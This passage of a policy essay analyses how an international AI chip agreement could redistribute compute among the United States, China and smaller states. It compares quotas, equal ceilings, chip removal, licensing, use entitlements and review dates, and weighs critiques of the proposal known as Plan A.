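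**Chips depend on a few suppliers.** This may be the most important difference, because it affects whether a country can gain from leaving the agreement. Belfield, whose Secure Chips Agreement borrows from the NPT, reports that each type of equipment covered by the main nuclear export-control group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Export controls on chips can therefore be harder to get around than those on nuclear equipment.

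Japan could leave the naval treaty and build ships beyond its limits. China's chip industry is still too small to do the same with chips, and American export controls could remain in place if China left an agreement. An unequal chip agreement could therefore last longer than the naval treaty, even if China came to resent it as much as Japan resented the treaty. That would change once China could make enough advanced chips at home.

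## Choosing terms that would change the distribution

An agreement can keep national custody, which leaves existing chips where they are, and still change how much compute each state ends up with. It could direct new chips to smaller holders, cap every state at the same level, or guarantee access to chips in other countries. These terms differ in cost and in what the states that gain compute could do with it if the agreement failed.

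### Quotas on new chips

A quota reserves part of each year's new supply for a state or group of states. If the United States received 40% of new chips, China 30% and everyone else 30%, the American share of the world stock would fall from 72% to 56% once the stock had doubled. China's share would rise from 10% to 20%, and everyone else's from 18% to 24%.

Even a generous quota can take a long time to produce equal holdings. If China received 40% of new chips and the United States 30%, the total stock would have to grow 7.2-fold before the two held the same amount. That would take a little over two years if the stock grew 2.5-fold a year, but eleven years if it grew 20% a year.

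A quota is probably easier to negotiate than removal because nobody has to give up any chips, but it would make American buyers wait. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the finances of a new 100-megawatt data center in the United States. It estimates that a one-year delay would cost about $550 million, or 5.5% of the site's roughly $10 billion life-cycle value, which is more than doubling the price of electricity would cost.

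A quota only permits a state to buy chips, and some states could not use theirs. According to the same study, most countries need two to three years to get from project approval to running chips. China could build quickly, but Beijing has refused most H200s, so China's quota would work only if the United States were required to license the sales and China were required to let the chips in.

A quota system would also need a rule for unused quotas. If they returned to the market, American buyers would probably take most of them and national shares would barely change. If states could sell them, the chips would go to the same buyers, but the smaller states would be paid. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A considers tradable limits of this kind for consumer hardware if production approaches twice its current level. Extending them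 to data center chips would be new.

Inspectors could check quotas by following chips from the factory to a declared facility. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) says supply-chain tracking would be enough to enforce caps on deployed data center compute, without special hardware on the chips. But inspectors would need the same access to Chinese factories as to Taiwanese ones. Otherwise China could import its full quota and make more chips at home.

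### Equal national ceilings

A ceiling sets the largest stock a state may hold. Assuming a world stock of 20 million H100e, the United States has 14.4 million, China 2 million and everyone else 3.6 million. An equal ceiling of 15 million would not restrict anyone yet, and one of 8 million would restrict only the United States, but neither would give China any chips.

If the ceiling is set by territory, the United States could comply by moving chips to allies. Shifting 12.4 million H100e to Canada and Japan would leave the United States and China with 10% each and everyone else with 80%, but American companies would own as many chips as before. To prevent this, the agreement would need a second ceiling set by ownership.

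Groups of states create a similar problem. With a ceiling of 2 million H100e per state, the 27 members of the European Union could together hold 54 million, more than the whole world had in autumn 2026. A draft should therefore specify how a jointly run site counts toward the ceilings.

### Two ways to reach an equal ceiling

The United States and China can reach equal holdings if the United States removes chips, China receives new ones, or both. The table uses the stock of 20 million H100e and assumes, for simplicity, that nobody retires chips and that other countries keep what they have.

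| Route | H100e required | World stock afterwards | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | None | 20 million | 72% | 10% | 18% |
| Removal to a ceiling of 2 million | 12.4 million removed | 7.6 million | 26% | 26% | 47% |
| New chips for China up to a ceiling of 14.4 million | 12.4 million added | 32.4 million | 44% | 44% | 11% |
| Transfer from the United States to China | 6.2 million moved | 20 million | 41% | 41% | 18% |

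Closing the present gap of 12.4 million H100e would take that many chips whether by removal or by growth. At any ceiling between 2 and 14.4 million, removals and additions would together total the same amount. With the 45 million H100e estimated for autumn 2026, the total would be 27.9 million.

Removal would raise the other countries' share from 18% to 47% without giving them any chips, but growth would lower it to 11%. To keep their share at 18% in the growth case, factories would have to supply another 2.7 million H100e, for a total of 15.1 million.

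World production in 2026 is about 33 million H100e, so China could receive 12.4 million in four and a half months if it got every new chip. But nearly all of these chips would have to come from foreign suppliers, so the United States would have to lift most of its export controls. China would also need about 12 gigawatts more power, by the rule of thumb of 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100e.

Removal would be far more expensive. By the same rule, 12.4 million H100e would fill 124 data centers of the size that Phillips-Robins and colleagues model. At $10 billion each, those data centers would be worth over $1.2 trillion. That total is probably too high, because the $10 billion is for a new site with Nvidia's GB200 chips, and many of the chips removed would be older.

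The cost of growth depends on whether the ceilings rise after China catches up. If both rise together and American buyers get 9.7 million H100e (78% of the diverted chips) four and a half months late, the total cost would be $17 to $34 billion. That range is based on the model's cost per site of $178 million for a three-month delay and $353 million for a six-month delay. If the ceiling stayed at 14.4 million, American companies would never get those chips and would lose much more.

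Hidden chips would also matter more after removal. Plan A's designers expect to locate 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The remaining 1.5% of a stock of 20 million H100e is 300,000. If a country at its ceiling also held all 300,000, it would exceed a ceiling of 2 million by 15%, but a ceiling of 14.4 million by only 2%.

### Removing chips or switching them off

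Destroying chips is the easiest form of removal to check, because inspectors can compare serial numbers with the register and watch the chips being destroyed. But the owner can never get the chips back, and most American chips are private property. Friedman points out that American courts decide property claims and Congress controls spending, so a president alone could not commit to giving up the chips.

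Storage is easier to reverse, which makes it more attractive but also weaker. Inspectors could seal the chips in a warehouse and count them periodically, but under national custody the state could break the seals and reinstall the chips. For removal to lengthen breakout time, another party needs to hold the stored chips or some essential part of the equipment.

Plan A uses storage to protect the parties' positions if the deal collapses. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* reports that countries would keep compute in "cold storage" in proportion to what they held before the deal: 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else. In 2040, the compute in use would be split 35%, 20% and 45%. If the parties destroyed the compute in use but kept the stored chips, the American lead over China would return to 10 to 1 from less than 2 to 1.

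A reserve like this might persuade Washington to accept more equal shares. Beijing might object that the United States would have less to lose from a collapse.

Chips could also stay in place and require a regularly renewed digital license to run. Aarne and Petrie discuss a version in which each bloc can disable much of the other's compute. They don't expect anyone would use this power often, but it would give a lagging state some leverage to ask for a slowdown or for shared technology. The license system could enforce a ceiling by withholding licenses from the chips above it.

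Both sides would need to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie warn that a bloc that designed the licensing mechanism could build in flaws and use them to restrict the other bloc's chips in unexpected ways. They suggest a jointly designed system, or two security processors, one from each bloc, that must agree. Existing chips don't have this hardware, so for some years inspectors would have to rely on seals and power connections.

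### Guaranteed use of chips held elsewhere

A use entitlement gives one country the right to use chips that another country holds. Suppose the United States reserved 6.2 million H100e on its territory for Chinese users. If each country otherwise used the chips it held, the United States and China would each use 8.2 million H100e, or 41% of the stock. The United States would still hold 72% of the stock, China 10% and other countries 18%, and nobody would move or destroy a chip.

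The reserved amount would be about six times ChinaTalk's April estimate of the compute Chinese companies rented abroad. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the revenue of a 100-megawatt site with Nvidia's Blackwell chips at nearly $200 million a month. At that rate, 6.2 million H100e would rent for roughly $150 billion a year, probably less if many of the chips were older. The agreement would have to specify whether users pay the market price, pay only running costs or get the compute free.

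Checking delivery is fairly simple, because users notice when their work runs slowly or not at all. They could also run test programs and compare the results with the host's records. Confidentiality is harder to check, because the host state might copy data or models and the user would have trouble proving it.

A host can also cut off access in a crisis. An agreement could reduce this risk by spreading the entitlement across several countries, or by giving a user who loses access the right to buy the same amount of compute. Entitlements for Chinese companies would need an exemption from the American rule on remote access.

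Some states may need models more than chips. Aarne and Petrie describe a way to share a leading model by installing it on secure hardware in the recipient's country. The recipient could use the model privately and the developer could not withdraw it, but the hardware would keep the recipient from copying it or removing its safeguards. The recipient would be better protected against a cut-off than if it rented chips, but it would still need enough chips to run the model.

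### Review dates

How a review date affects the distribution of chips depends on what happens if the parties cannot agree on new terms. If the old terms continue, a deadlock favors whoever benefits from them. If all limits lapse, the state that expects to win a renewed race has the stronger position. An agreement could instead provide for an automatic change. For example, smaller holders' share of new supply could rise by five percentage points at each review unless all parties choose otherwise.

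The interval between reviews should probably be short. A five-year term like SALT I's would be too long at the present rate of growth. A review every two years would fit better, though the parties could wait longer after a production halt. Each review would need an updated register and a recount by inspectors. The agreement should fix the counting date in advance or keep it secret, so that states do not buy chips just before it.

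Frequent reviews would give dissatisfied states more opportunities to threaten to leave, and would make it harder for owners to plan investments. Some rules, such as those on inspection, could therefore be permanent, while quotas expire. Aarne and Petrie consider a similar arrangement for rules built into chips, in which updates expire and a basic set of rules remains as a fallback.

### Foreign sites as the alternative to custody

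Plan A would give up national custody for most compute. According to Forethought, nearly all American data centers would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China's would be in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular messages from the other country to keep running. American companies could still use their chips remotely, so the share of chips on American territory could fall almost to zero while the share Americans use stayed the same.

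Moving chips therefore changes who can seize or destroy them, but it redistributes their use only if the agreement also changes who has access. International sites would work the same way. Friedman objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, and that valuable, exposed data centers could tempt states to strike first. In Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one critic doubts that Canadian voters would accept the Chinese sites. Zvi does not think this is an especially hard part of the problem if the economics work.

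### What governments want, and what analysts think they want

#### The United States

The United States openly aims to keep its lead in AI. In his preface to the AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. CNAS (2025) reports that the administration also wants American AI to become the "gold standard" worldwide and allies to build on it. The plan's table of contents, which Chiang reproduces, lists sections on exporting AI to allies, countering Chinese influence in international bodies and enforcing controls on compute exports.

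The Biden administration also wanted to preserve the lead, but relied more on restricting access. Its Diffusion Framework of January 2025 required licenses worldwide and exempted those who met American conditions, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*. Allies and partners objected, and Trump withdrew it. Sun notes in *China's quest for AI self-reliance undeterred by Trump's new action plan* that the restrictions on China stayed in place.

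Quotas for American allies would fit this policy reasonably well, but an equal ceiling for the United States and China would contradict it. The closest thing to a quota for China in American rules is the limit on H200 exports.

Outside government, Phillips-Robins and colleagues make a broader case for keeping most compute in democracies. They argue that authoritarian governments would use a lead for repression and military dominance, and would be more likely to hide accidents. They want democracies to stay ahead, but do not ask for a faster build-out overall. On this view, moving compute from the United States to France or South Korea would do little harm, but moving it to China would do a great deal.

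#### China

Friedman describes official Chinese policy as combining support for international AI safety with sovereignty, "development rights" and the country's own technological capacity. Development rights are an argument for access to compute, and the emphasis on sovereignty suggests that rented chips would be a poor substitute for chips in China. But these principles do not set how large a share of compute would be enough.

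Analysts disagree about what China would accept. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want AI as a general-purpose technology for many industries, not artificial general intelligence. If so, they might give up large training runs fairly easily but insist on plenty of compute for inference. Friedman thinks they might prefer a weaker AI industry under their own control to a stronger one that depends on an international consortium. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay, argues that China had to choose between indefinite American dominance and self-sufficiency, and chose self-sufficiency.

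#### States with little compute

Researchers have made the most developed case for these states, so it shows what their governments might want, not what they have asked for. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue that mid-sized economies have to choose between dependency and weakness. If they adopt American or Chinese AI, the supplier can copy their data, withhold its best models or cut them off, but if they don't, they fall behind economically and militarily.

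Abecassis and colleagues propose that these states pool their compute. The cost of running a model grows with the number of users in each country, but the cost of training one does not, so several countries can share a training run that none could afford alone. The partnership could start with rented chips, but they warn that renting creates vulnerabilities over time. They want the partnership to minimize its use of chips that are abroad or foreign-owned.

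A use entitlement would therefore give these states only part of what is requested in the memo. A quota that several states can combine at one site would suit them better, particularly if it came with a right to buy. Under a strict training limit, they would have less reason to pool compute for training, and each country's supply of compute for inference would matter more.

Plan A offers other countries data centers on their territory, access to AI and a share of future wealth. Astral Codex Ten calls this "a nice gesture" that the deal does not strictly need, because no other country could do much with AI. Countries that make essential chips or chipmaking machines might disagree, and Friedman expects them to bargain for exemptions, security guarantees and access to technology.

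### Is Plan A an acceptable bargain?

Plan A deliberately redistributes AI capability. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, one of its four principles is to let several companies in several countries reach comparable levels. Critics of Plan A disagree about which side would refuse the plan.

Friedman thinks either side might reject a deal. China would gain access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American lead as containment. Better inspections cannot solve this, because they show whether a state is complying but give it no reason to accept the terms.

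Forethought worries that if the deal fails, China could win a renewed race, because by then it would have nearly caught up in compute and would know the published algorithms. Its larger industry might also help. Forethought considers this objection "far from decisive" and thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance. Forethought would still prefer a variant that keeps more of the present balance.

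A commenter on AI Futures Project's site describes the plan as the United States giving up part of its lead in exchange for several years of safety research. The commenter adds that slowing the United States could be a goal in itself for China, in which case China would gain from joining even if its own secret project failed.

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China would see any need for such an invasive agreement. China leads in many industries, and its leaders may not believe that being eight months behind in AI would be fatal. Astral Codex Ten, by contrast, argues that an "enforced tie" would be in China's favor because China is losing the race.

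Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads AI Futures Project, agreed in his reply to the essay that China would have less reason to want a deal if it caught up, but said the United States would then have more. This is a fair point about incentives, but it does not answer Friedman, because both governments must want a treaty at the same time. On the lack of decision procedures, he invited critics to propose better ones and argued that transparency and mutual vulnerability would already improve on the present situation. Zvi argues that anyone who says America or China would never agree should work out an alternative.

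Plan A does not claim that agreement is likely. According to Friedman, its authors individually put the chance of the plan happening at 3 to 15%, and their analysis gives a roughly 48% chance that the deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman would start with smaller steps, including inspections of declared civilian sites and export-control relief that the United States could reverse.

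### Weighing breakout against refusal

The main objection to redistribution is that more states could break out, but this applies much more to adding chips than to removing them. If new chips raised China to 14.4 million H100e, China could complete a run of 10^29 FLOP in about 200 days, as the United States already could. If the United States instead came down to 2 million, both would need about four years. The number of capable states also matters, because each has to worry about all the others.

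Forethought adds that a larger world stock of compute would make any breakout more dangerous. It estimates that compute under Plan A would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By AI Futures Project's own rule, ten times the compute makes an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about five times faster. The hundredfold growth by 2033 would therefore make it about 25 times faster. Forethought leans towards at first banning new compute and chip factories, which would also stop redistribution through new chips.

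The main objection to a freeze is that states left behind have reason to refuse it or leave. China's reason would grow stronger as its chip factories improved, and a permanent freeze would require it to give up those gains in advance. States with little compute have less power to break an agreement, but they could refuse to join, host undeclared chips or withhold parts of the supply chain.

Use entitlements address both objections best, because they give other states more compute without giving them chips they could seize for a forbidden run. Because the host can withdraw them, though, China is unlikely to accept them as a permanent substitute for its own chips. They would be more credible with a review date after which China and smaller holders automatically receive larger quotas of new chips. But those quotas would also shorten breakout times, so the United States would have good reason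 to make the increases conditional on inspections having worked until then.
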